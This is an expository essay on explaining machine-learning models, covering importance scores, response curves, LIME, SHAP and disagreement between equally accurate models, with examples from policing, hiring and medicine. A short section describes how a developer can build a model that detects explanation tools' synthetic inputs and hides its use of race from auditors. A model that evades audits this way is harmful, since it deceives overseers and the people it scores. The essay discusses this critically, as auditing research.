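Berk and colleagues considered several explanations. More residents might mean more potential offenders and victims, but then the curve shouldn't level off. The number might be a proxy for the African-American share of the population, but the model included that share as a separate predictor, which ranked only fourteenth. The model also included household income. They suspected that the number was a proxy for something else about the neighbourhood, such as concentrated poverty or weak informal social control, and left the question to future research.

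The developers knew the direction, shape and thresholds of a racial predictor in a criminal justice tool, but they still couldn't say why it behaved as it did. The plotting method may be part of the reason. To find the curve's height at 60,000, it assigns 60,000 African-American residents to every ZIP code, including those with smaller total populations, and leaves the African-American share unchanged. Such places can't exist, so the forest's training data included none, and a forest's predictions tend to flatten beyond the range of its training data. The upper plateau may therefore reflect the plotting method more than actual patterns in Philadelphia.

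### What averaging hides

Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average over everyone in the data. In model A, setting the first factor to "present" for everyone gives half of them a high-risk prediction, because only half have the second factor. Setting it to "absent" also gives half of them a high-risk prediction. The curve is therefore flat at 50%, as are the curves for the second factor and for both factors in model B. A reader with the importance table and the curves would conclude that each factor matters a great deal and that changing it makes no difference, and still couldn't tell model A from model B.

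Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in real data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, they modelled the risk of dying from pneumonia using records of 14,199 patients. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age. Among patients with cancer, it was highest for the youngest and lower for those who developed cancer later in life, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. If most patients didn't have cancer, a single age curve for both groups would slope upwards, and a doctor relying on it would wrongly take a 20-year-old cancer patient's youth as a sign of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues could see the reversal because their model included a term for age and cancer together. It was an early form of explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per predictor and a few terms for pairs of predictors.

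An individual conditional expectation plot, which Padmanabhan and colleagues cover alongside partial dependence, draws a separate line for each person instead of averaging them. For model A, half the lines would go up and half would go down, so the interaction would be obvious. But model B would produce the same set of lines, and a reader could tell the models apart only by knowing which line belongs to whom. Plotting both factors together would also distinguish them, because with only two factors that plot shows the whole model. But if a model has three factors and predicts high risk when an odd number are present, every two-factor plot is flat as well.

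Few real models are this awkward. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues needed only 10 of 1,035 possible pairs of variables to predict at least as well as a random forest. Response curves may therefore be a decent guide to the overall behavior of many models. But a flat or smooth curve looks the same whether or not it hides an interaction, so a reader can't tell from the curve when to distrust it.

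### The claim that machine learning is not a black box

In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviews research on hiring and concludes that machine learning for personnel selection is not a "black box" and that people can understand and explain it.

Campion argues that employers can always find out what a model scores. They can list its variables and see how much weight each one gets, or use SHAP plots for more complex models. If the model scores written answers, they can read the words it uses, such as "discount", "apologize" and "delivery" in a customer service exercise. They can also check whether its scores agree with other measures, such as personality tests. Campion considers the model's accuracy relevant to explaining it too. He accepts that there may be thousands of variables, but says a manager willing to spend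 a couple of hours can understand them.

Much of this is useful. An employer who knows what a model scores can check that it is relevant to the job, and can keep out information such as where an applicant went to school. Both are hard to do with a human interviewer. But in this sense, a score is "explained" once the employer knows what goes into it and whether it behaves as a measure of a good candidate should. By that standard, models A and B are both fully explained, because they use the same two variables with the same importance and are both perfectly accurate.

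In a linear regression, each variable's weight has a sign and a size, and anyone with the weights and an applicant's file can work out the applicant's score by hand. Campion argues that people can examine newer algorithms like any traditional statistical model because virtually all of them give some measure of each variable's weight. For a random forest, however, that measure is usually an importance score, which has no sign and can't be used to calculate an applicant's score. Campion's claim is right about regression, but it holds for a forest only in the weaker sense that people can see how important each variable is. If a rejected applicant asked why, the importance scores would provide only a list of the things the employer looks at.

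### What an explanation has to do

Philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades what people want when they ask why something happened. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and argued that designers of explanations for AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions instead of this research. His first major finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why *P* happened usually want to know why *P* rather than *Q* happened, even if they don't mention *Q*.

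The officer handling the 24-year-old's case might want to know why the model flagged him rather than passing him, or why it flagged him rather than another man with a similar record. The importance chart is the same for everyone, so the officer can't use it to answer either question.

Contrastive questions can be easier to answer than plain ones. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports a 1990 argument by Lipton that an answer needs to cover only the difference between the two cases, and can be complete without listing every cause. If two files are identical except for a gun conviction, and a forest flags only one of them, the conviction accounts for the difference. We can see this without reading the forest's millions of decision points. Real files usually differ in many ways at once, which makes the explanation harder to find, but it may still be short.

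In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward's related test is whether an explanation lets people say what would have happened if things had been different. Anyone with access to the model can check this directly by deleting the gun conviction from the man's file and running the forest again. If the flag disappears, the conviction made the difference, given everything else in the file.

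Permutation importance involves thousands of trials of this kind, but it averages the results over everyone, which removes the individual results the officer needed.

Woodward's test and Miller's are similar but not identical. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. A contrastive explanation explains the difference between two outcomes, such as why a system recommended one treatment rather than another. An officer could reasonably want both kinds of explanation.

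Miller also found that citing statistical relationships is less effective than citing causes. "Young men with gun convictions are charged with murder more often" is an unsatisfying answer unless it comes with a reason for the pattern. His evidence is limited here because it concerns how people explain things to each other, and what they ask for and accept can differ from what is true. A short, contrastive, satisfying answer could still misdescribe the model. He also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular facts, which suits the officer's question better than a scientist's.

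### Asthma and pneumonia

Anyone with access to the model can test whether the gun conviction caused it to flag the man, but running the model again can't show whether anything in his file would cause him to kill, because that is a question about the world. People easily mistake the first kind of cause for the second, and the best-known example of how dangerous this can be comes from a project on pneumonia in the mid-1990s.

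The project's aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods, with models trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one of the project's data sets, a neural network ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

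Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients whose lower risk depended on intensive care.

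An importance chart would have made this mistake harder to catch. If a model relies on asthma, asthma appears on the chart, and a doctor would expect to see it there because asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Philadelphia's officials relied on checking whether the important variables made sense. That same check would have increased the doctor's confidence in a model that wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk.

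A response curve would have been more useful because it would have shown lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it by hand. They could also have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma variable, but they rejected it because they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned to predict lower risk for them.

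Their caution looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model they could read and found two patterns the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but hadn't confirmed it.

The original researchers found the asthma pattern in a readable model and inferred that the neural network must have learned it too. The pattern was correct as a prediction. The test patients had received the same special care as the training patients, so rating asthma as low risk improved a model's test score. Yet people now often describe the case as a black box getting something wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, write that a black-box model "incorrectly learned" that asthma patients were at lower risk.

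Caruana (2022) says that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. He considers it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it, and the patient records contain little evidence about that because nearly everyone in them received the care.

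*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the treatment to the model as a predictor. After retraining, the model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This seems plausible, but it depends on good treatment records and enough asthma patients who didn't get intensive treatment. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone would also have to enter treatment it had not yet given.

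Importance scores can mislead people about causes even when no treatment is involved. In *Development and Internal Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to identify which of 410 adolescents with depression had injured themselves in the past year. Sex ranked second by impurity reduction, and two thyroid measurements, total triiodothyronine and thyroid-stimulating hormone, ranked fourth and fifth. All three were also in the top five by mean absolute SHAP value.

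When the researchers shuffled each of the three predictors among the 123 patients held back for testing, the model did no worse. A forest that used only the blood measurements did about as well as guessing. Removing sex and retraining made the model slightly better, though the difference is probably noise with so few patients. A clinician might still take the thyroid results as a reason to investigate or treat thyroid problems.

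The timing is an even bigger problem for a causal reading. The blood tests were done at the assessment, but the self-injury had happened during the year before it. An unusual hormone level could reflect medication, poor nutrition or the self-injury itself. Liu and colleagues say that their importance scores are not evidence of causes or of targets for treatment.

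## Do explanations of single predictions fill the gap?

Importance scores and response curves describe how a model behaves over many people. LIME and SHAP, the two most common methods for explaining a single prediction, each produce an attribution, which divides that prediction among the predictors. For the flagged 24-year-old in Philadelphia, an attribution might credit so many points to his age and so many to his gun conviction. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend both methods to clinicians who want to know why a specific patient received a prediction, and say that SHAP is often considered the "gold standard".

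### LIME fits a simple model around one case

To explain one person's prediction with LIME, the computer does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the person's file.
2. It runs the copies through the black box and records the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a short linear model to the weighted predictions.

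The linear model is the one that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + penalty

where *z* is an altered file, π(*z*) is its weight, *f* is the black box and *g* is the linear model. The penalty keeps *g* short. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A linear explanation can misrepresent model A, which predicts high risk (1) when exactly one of two factors is present and low risk (0) otherwise. Suppose a person has only the first factor, and a linear model is fitted to the four possible files, with each change from the person's own file halving a file's weight. Without a penalty, the best linear model credits one third to each of the person's two recorded facts, having the first factor and lacking the second. It estimates this person's risk at 0.78, while model A predicts 1. If both facts changed, the linear model would estimate 0.11, but model A would still predict 1.

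The answer also depends on how quickly the weights fall. If each change multiplies a file's weight by *w*, each fact gets a credit of (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). The credit is 0.82 when *w* is 0.1 and zero when *w* is 1, which gives all four files equal weight. The analyst has to choose *w*, because nothing about the person or the model determines it.

### SHAP divides the prediction

SHAP asks how the expected prediction changes as the person's recorded facts become known one at a time, and averages over every order in which they could become known. The amount credited to predictor *j* is

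φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the facts in *S* are known, and the other symbols are as in the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold formula. The amounts always satisfy

Σ φ(*j*) = this person's prediction − the baseline

where the baseline is the average prediction when nothing is known. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. SHAP might credit +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications, which makes +5.

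Model A's baseline is 0.5, because half of all people get a high-risk prediction. For the person with only the first factor, learning that this factor is present leaves the average prediction at 0.5, since the second is equally likely to be present or absent. Learning that the second is absent then raises it to 1. In this order, the first factor gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. In the opposite order, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0, so each factor's average is +0.25. The two averages add up to 0.5, the difference between this person's prediction and the baseline.

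This is more than an importance chart shows. Model B makes the opposite prediction for the same person, and SHAP gives each factor −0.25, so the attribution distinguishes the two models.

But a clinician who sees +4 for blood pressure may well conclude that the patient's risk would be 4 points lower with an average blood pressure. That is roughly right for a model that adds up a separate effect for each predictor, but it can be badly wrong for other models. The table compares model A with an additive model that starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 if the first factor is present and subtracts 0.5 if the second is present. Both models have a baseline of 0.5, and in both, SHAP gives this person +0.25 for each factor.

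| Change to the person's file | Model A predicts | The additive model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add the second factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do both | 1 | 0 |

The attribution doesn't show that changing either factor alone in model A lowers the prediction all the way, or that changing both doesn't lower it at all.

An extension of SHAP also assigns credit to pairs of predictors. In model A it gives +0.5 to the pair and nothing to either factor alone, so a reader can see that the combination matters. Philadelphia's 12-predictor model would have 66 such pairs for each person, and a rule that depended on three factors at once could still go undetected.

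The main argument for SHAP is a mathematical proof that Shapley values are the only attribution with certain desirable properties, one of which is that the parts sum to the prediction (*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, 2025). But the proof takes *v* as given, so someone first has to decide what the model "predicts on average" when some facts are unknown. Most of the technical objections to SHAP concern that decision.

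### Choosing the baseline and filling in the blanks

A SHAP value is always relative to some comparison group, usually the training data. For the same person and model A, different groups give these attributions:

| Comparison group | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither factor | +1 | 0 |
| People with both factors | 0 | +1 |
| People with only the second factor | 0 | 0 |
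| People with only the first factor | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The last row is the average of the four above it. Each of those four answers a clear question, such as why this person is high-risk when someone with neither factor is not. The average is much harder to put into words. An analyst can turn this objection into an advantage by choosing a comparison group that matches the question, whereas a standard SHAP plot compares the person with everyone.

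The other choice is how to fill in the facts that are still unknown. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two ways. The observational version averages over people who match the known facts, and the interventional version draws the unknown facts from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The two versions agree when predictors are independent, as in model A, but court and hospital records contain many dependent predictors.

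Suppose a model uses only the number of prior convictions, and the file also contains an exact copy of that number, which the model ignores. One man's convictions put his prediction 0.2 above average. The interventional version credits 0.2 to the column the model uses and nothing to the copy. The observational version credits 0.1 to each, because the two columns contain the same information. If the ignored column were race, and race were correlated with convictions, the observational version could credit race even though the model doesn't use it.

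An auditor asking what a model uses should therefore prefer the interventional version, but it feeds the model impossible combinations of facts, as in the Boston house-price example. Both versions are defensible, but readers need to know which one produced a plot to interpret it.

### Credit for predictors that make no difference

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a more basic objection that applies even to exact Shapley values. They call a set of facts sufficient if fixing those facts guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the file contains. A predictor is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any fact were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and changing the prediction never requires changing it.

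*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example of a tree with two yes-or-no predictors. If the first is present, the tree predicts 1 without using the second. If the first is absent, it predicts 1.5 when the second is present and −0.5 when it is absent. All four combinations are equally likely, so the baseline is 0.75.

For a person with both, only the first predictor can change the prediction, so only the first is relevant. Learning the first predictor's value moves the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1 if the second is unknown, and from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already known. These changes, +0.25 and −0.25, average to zero. Learning the second moves the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1.25 if the first is unknown and has no effect if the first is already known, so the second gets the average, +0.25. SHAP therefore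 gives all the credit to the second predictor, even though it made no difference to this person's prediction and the first determined it.

Marques-Silva and Huang looked for such cases in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant variable outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant variable ranked first for at least one input. These percentages overstate the risk for any one person, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Based on their totals, the first problem affects about 10% of individual predictions and the second affects 0.16%. The count also treats every possible function as equally likely, whereas real models are mostly smoother than a randomly chosen function. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any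 number of variables, but does not show how often it arises in practice.

A defender of SHAP can reply that its values correctly measure what they are defined to measure, since learning that the second predictor is present does raise the expected prediction when the first is not yet known. A reader might find nothing wrong with the arithmetic either way but object that the officer wants to know what produced *this* flag, and that a zero beside the deciding predictor is misleading for that purpose.

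Supporters more often point to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence that mentions its use in discoveries published in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with the tool. They also doubt that expert review of the results is a sufficient safeguard. The asthma case supports this doubt, since a doctor would have expected to see asthma among the important variables.

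In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva trace the fault to *v* rather than to the Shapley formula, which suggests changing *v*. Their later work sets *v*(*S*) to 1 if the facts in *S* are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if they aren't. In the small tree, the first predictor then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as one would hope. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value for the same purpose.

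In models A and B, guaranteeing any prediction requires both facts, so the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for everyone. These scores no longer show the direction, which ordinary SHAP gets right, and they still don't show that changing both factors leaves the prediction unchanged.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few predictors. Average overlap was close to zero on several larger data sets, but it was 0.84 on the small iris flower data set and 0.70 on another simple one, so their report of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. The comparison shows that the choice of *v* matters a great deal, but it can't show which ranking is more useful to a reader.

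### What an attribution can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in one predictor. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up one curve per predictor, each predictor's attribution depends only on its own curve.

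The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single predictor. Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone, and the person is 24. The SHAP value for age is the prediction at 24 minus the average prediction over everybody. Now suppose two such models make the same prediction at 24, but one's curve slopes upwards there and the other's slopes downwards. Their average predictions can be made equal by adjusting one of the curves at a distant age, say 60. Both models then give the same attribution at 24, so the user can't tell from it whether being a year older would raise or lower the predicted risk.

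The theorem generalises this to any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. A test that relies only on the attribution can't guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than the rate of false alarms it risks, which is no better than guessing. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the predictor raises the prediction, or a zero that the predictor has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a cancer-trial research team that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

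The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the comparison group includes people outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough for predictions to vary freely outside that range. This is usually true of neural networks but not of linear models, which every common attribution method describes correctly. Random forests predict in steps, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, although model A and its additive twin show the same kind of ambiguity.

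The theorem is about the worst case, and models trained in the ordinary way may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested such models, using neural networks trained on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They trained ten networks per data set and changed one predictor at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They then checked whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output and which predictors the output was sensitive to.

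SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the simple slope of the model's output did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour for inputs close to the person's. They failed on others, and there was no way to know in advance which tasks they would work on. This is fairly strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes. It is weaker evidence about forests, or about whether SHAP is useful for other questions.

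Their remedy is to run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input does, and a user wants to know whether moving one predictor by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after only five runs, with no false alarms. Checking ten predictors jointly takes about 20,000 runs. A forest's output can jump, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. But for a predictor such as the number of gun convictions, an analyst can try every value.

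### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. Explanations can conflict even for Model A. Another method, Tree Interpreter, follows a person down a decision tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the predictor used at that split. If the tree splits on the first factor first, the average stays at 0.5 after that split and rises to 1 after the second.

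| Method | Credit to first factor | Credit to second factor |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, each change cuts a file's weight to a tenth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LIME, all files weigh the same | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tree Interpreter | 0 | 0.5 |

All four rows describe the same prediction by the same model, and none contains a calculation error. If the tree split on the second factor first, Tree Interpreter would swap the two factors' credits, even though every prediction would stay the same.

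Ayad and colleagues applied six methods to tree-based models and found that the results differed in both size and sign. In their synthetic tests, the SHAP methods always gave more importance to one of two predictors, although half the data sets followed the same "exactly one" rule as model A, where both matter equally. Some of the forests had learned to rely more on one predictor, so the methods may not be the only cause of the imbalance.

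Disagreement between methods is less alarming if they measure different things, as they do here. But a bar chart of credits looks the same whichever one it shows, and a developer who dislikes one chart can publish another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but it changes the model, and two methods can still give the same misleading explanation.

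### Models built to deceive

A developer can also exploit the way LIME and SHAP work to hide the use of a prohibited predictor such as race. Both methods test a model mainly on made-up files, many of which are recognisably fake because they combine facts that don't occur together. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could train a detector to spot these fakes. The system then uses the prohibited predictor for real people and something harmless when it detects a fake, so an auditor who runs LIME or SHAP sees mostly the harmless behaviour.

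The trick works only if the fakes are easy to recognise, so it would fail in model A, where every combination of factors occurs among real people. It also needs an auditor who can only submit files and read off predictions, because someone with access to the system's code could find the detector. Even an auditor without the code could compare predictions for real people instead. So the attack is mainly a problem where a secretive developer supplies the model and an outsider relies on a standard plot to check it.

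### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", at least some of the time. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
2. Anyone who had such an explanation could use it in place of the black box, which would then be unnecessary.
3. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.
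4. People can't tell for certain which explanations are the inaccurate ones, so they can't fully trust any of them, or the black box either.

If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin adds that an explanation could match every prediction and still misdescribe how the model makes them. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, while an explanation reproduces its predictions using race, which is correlated with both. Telling a defendant that the model flagged him because he is black would then be false.

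The argument works well against LIME, whose linear model is a simplified copy of the black box. The copy of model A gave 0.78 where model A gave 1, and was badly wrong about the effect of changing both factors.

Exact attributions for trees are a harder case. Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for trees and forests, uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values without sampling. For every person, these values add up exactly to the model's output. But they can't replace the forest, because calculating them for the next person requires it. The first premise therefore holds for a copy of the whole model but fails for this kind of explanation, because a true statement about one prediction can leave out most of the model.

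The Tree SHAP values of +0.25 in model A are exactly right, but they don't show what would happen if a factor changed. Rudin makes this point separately, saying that an explanation can be correct and still omit so much that it makes no sense. She suggests calling many of these outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name suits exact attributions, and their incompleteness is a better argument against relying on them than inaccuracy is.

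Sufficient sets are stronger evidence against the claim that every explanation must sometimes be wrong. In the small tree from Létoffé and colleagues, the statement "whenever the first predictor is present, the prediction is 1" is short, easy to check and always true, yet far from a copy of the tree. For the flagged man in Philadelphia, a similar statement might be that the forest flags anyone with his age, gun record and age at first court contact, whatever else is in the file.

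Computers can find such sets quickly for some kinds of model, but the search is computationally hard for others. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so they can't guarantee it for all cases. A set may also include most of the file, as in model A, where it contains both factors. Nobody has reported how long these statements would be for a forest like Philadelphia's.

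## Do equally accurate models agree on which variables matter?

Each importance score or attribution described so far applies to a single trained model. The model's developers could usually have used the same data to train another model that predicted about as well but relied on different variables. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

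How much the effect matters depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how Philadelphia's forest used gun convictions has to study that forest, and other models matter little. A criminologist who wants to know how much gun convictions help to predict murder is asking about the outcome, and the forest is only one of many models that could be used to answer that question.

### How high and how low a score can go

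A Rashomon set consists of all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well. A model *f* belongs to the set if

error(*f*) ≤ error(reference model) + ε

where ε is a margin that the analyst chooses. The reference can be the most accurate model of that kind, or one that people already use, such as a hospital's flowchart.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model class reliance as the range of a predictor's permutation importance within this set, from the model that relies on it least to the model that relies on it most. They mainly calculate importance by dividing the error after shuffling by the error before, so a score of 1 means no reliance. The earlier formula for permutation importance subtracts the error before shuffling from the error after, so a score of 0 means no reliance.

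The earlier example with two copies of *x* shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the outcome is now *x* plus random noise, each with variance 1. A linear model can give the first copy any weight *w* from 0 to 1 and the second copy the rest. Every such model makes the same predictions, and its only error is the noise. But shuffling the first copy increases the error by 2*w*², which ranges from 0 to 2 depending on the model.

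The last column below also includes models whose error is up to 1% larger than the best model's. Their two weights can add up to anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. Importance is rounded to one decimal place.

| Predictor shuffled | Range among the best models | Range with a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| First copy alone | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| Second copy alone | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| Both copies together | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

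One developer could publish an importance chart that ranks the first copy of a variable highest and puts the second at zero, and another could publish the reverse. Each chart would correctly describe its own model, and the two models would be equally accurate.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that if the highest score in the range is low, no good model relies much on the predictor, and developers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest score is high, they suggest that every good model needs the predictor. Neither case applies to either copy here, although the last row shows that every good model needs *x*. The definition also covers groups of predictors, so an analyst can group overlapping predictors before calculating the range.

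Race ranked seventh of 21 predictors in the Philadelphia chart, but leaving it out increased forecasting error by only about 2%. If officials would accept 2% more error, the range of importance for race starts at zero, because a model that ignores race would be accurate enough. The chart is evidence that one forest relied on race, but it gives no reason to think that a forecast must use race to be accurate.

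The range is partly arbitrary, because it depends on the margin and on which kinds of model the analyst includes. It can also be hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues have practical methods for linear models and for one flexible family that can represent curves and interactions, but they describe calculating the range for neural networks as an open problem.

### The same prediction for different reasons

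The two-copy example is artificial, so it can't show how often real models disagree. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured this on 24 public data sets from fields including medicine, credit and criminal justice. A hypothesis class is a family of models with the same general form, such as trees or linear models.

On each data set, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (a random forest and three versions of gradient boosting) and a logistic regression, and repeated this with three random seeds. The tree-based models were right about 82% of the time on average, and the regression 79%. The comparison used only the 68.3% of test cases for which all five models gave the same yes-or-no prediction. For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana ranked the predictors by their SHAP values in each model and compared the rankings between each pair of models,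 for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

The preprint compares the top three predictors in pairs of models across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three. They shared one or two in 68.8% of pairs and none in 8.0%. Tree-based models and the regression disagreed most, with at least one difference in 87.6% of such pairs.

The full rankings followed the same pattern. Thackshanaramana compared them using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression. In 35.4% of all pairs, it fell below 0.5, the preprint's threshold for substantial disagreement. That share ranged from 12% on a banknote data set with four predictors to 61% on a text data set with 856.

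These explanations could give people quite different ideas of the same decision. One example uses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and public records of defendants it scored. Among defendants both models rated high-risk, prior convictions received the most credit under gradient boosting (38%), and age received the most under logistic regression (42%).

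### Why tree-based and linear models differ

Thackshanaramana offers a theorem to explain the gap. If the outcome depends on at least one interaction between predictors, tree-based models that make the same predictions agree with one another about SHAP rankings more than they agree with linear models. The gap remains however much data there is, and more interactions can't reduce it. It disappears only if there are no interactions or if the two classes of model can represent the same relationships.

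The reason lies in how SHAP treats a linear model. The value for predictor *j* is simply

φ(*j*) = weight(*j*) × (this person's value − the average value)

so it can't depend on any of the person's other facts. In a tree-based model it can, so the credit for a gun conviction might vary with the person's age.

This mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the gap will be. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that it puts no firm bound on how strongly the guarantee applies when interactions are weak. Thackshanaramana also says that virtually every real data set with correlated predictors meets the condition, but this confuses correlation with interaction, since the effects of correlated predictors can simply add up. In the proof, tree-based models approach perfect agreement as the data grow, whereas their average correlation in the study was 0.68.

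A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks disagreed substantially almost as often as a linear and a tree-based model did, so developers can't get a stable explanation just by settling on one class of model. Thackshanaramana suspects that the networks' random starting weights and training order led them to different solutions, but didn't test this and calls that a limitation.

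In the experiment that Thackshanaramana calls the preprint's central result, the models trained on identical cases. Two gradient boosting models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 for gradient boosting and logistic regression. The author concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But the boosting program, XGBoost, makes no random choices under its default settings, which the study used elsewhere, so the two boosting models were probably identical.

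Two other features of the study may exaggerate the role of model class. The regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree-based models, so some of the disagreement may reflect a worse model. The SHAP values also came from different procedures, Tree SHAP for the trees and a sampling method for the regression, which can fill in unknown facts differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap between the average correlations fell from 0.26 to 0.08. That test covered only five data sets, and LIME's linear approximation may hide real differences. Still, Thackshanaramana accepts that the size of the effect may be partly specific to SHAP.

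There is fairly good evidence that explanations of the same prediction often differ between accurate models, but weaker evidence that model class is the main cause.

### Which findings survive a change of model

Medical researchers often train several models on the same patients, and their results suggest that a very strong predictor usually stays near the top of the importance ranking while the order of the others changes. In *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning*, Hertel, Strahm and colleagues (2026) followed 255 patients aged 12 to 17 from a clinic in Heidelberg, 96 of whom attempted suicide over the next two years. The researchers trained four algorithms on 44 predictors. Given one patient who attempted suicide and one who didn't, the resulting models assigned the higher risk to the one who did between 72% and 79% of the time.

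A previous suicide attempt was the most important predictor in all four models. Age, the patient's own estimate of the chance of future self-injury, and the clinician's rating of severity were also consistently important. But most of the 44 predictors had no stable score or rank. A clinician could reasonably trust the finding about previous attempts, which earlier research also supports, but would have little basis for acting on a predictor that happened to rank eighth in one model.

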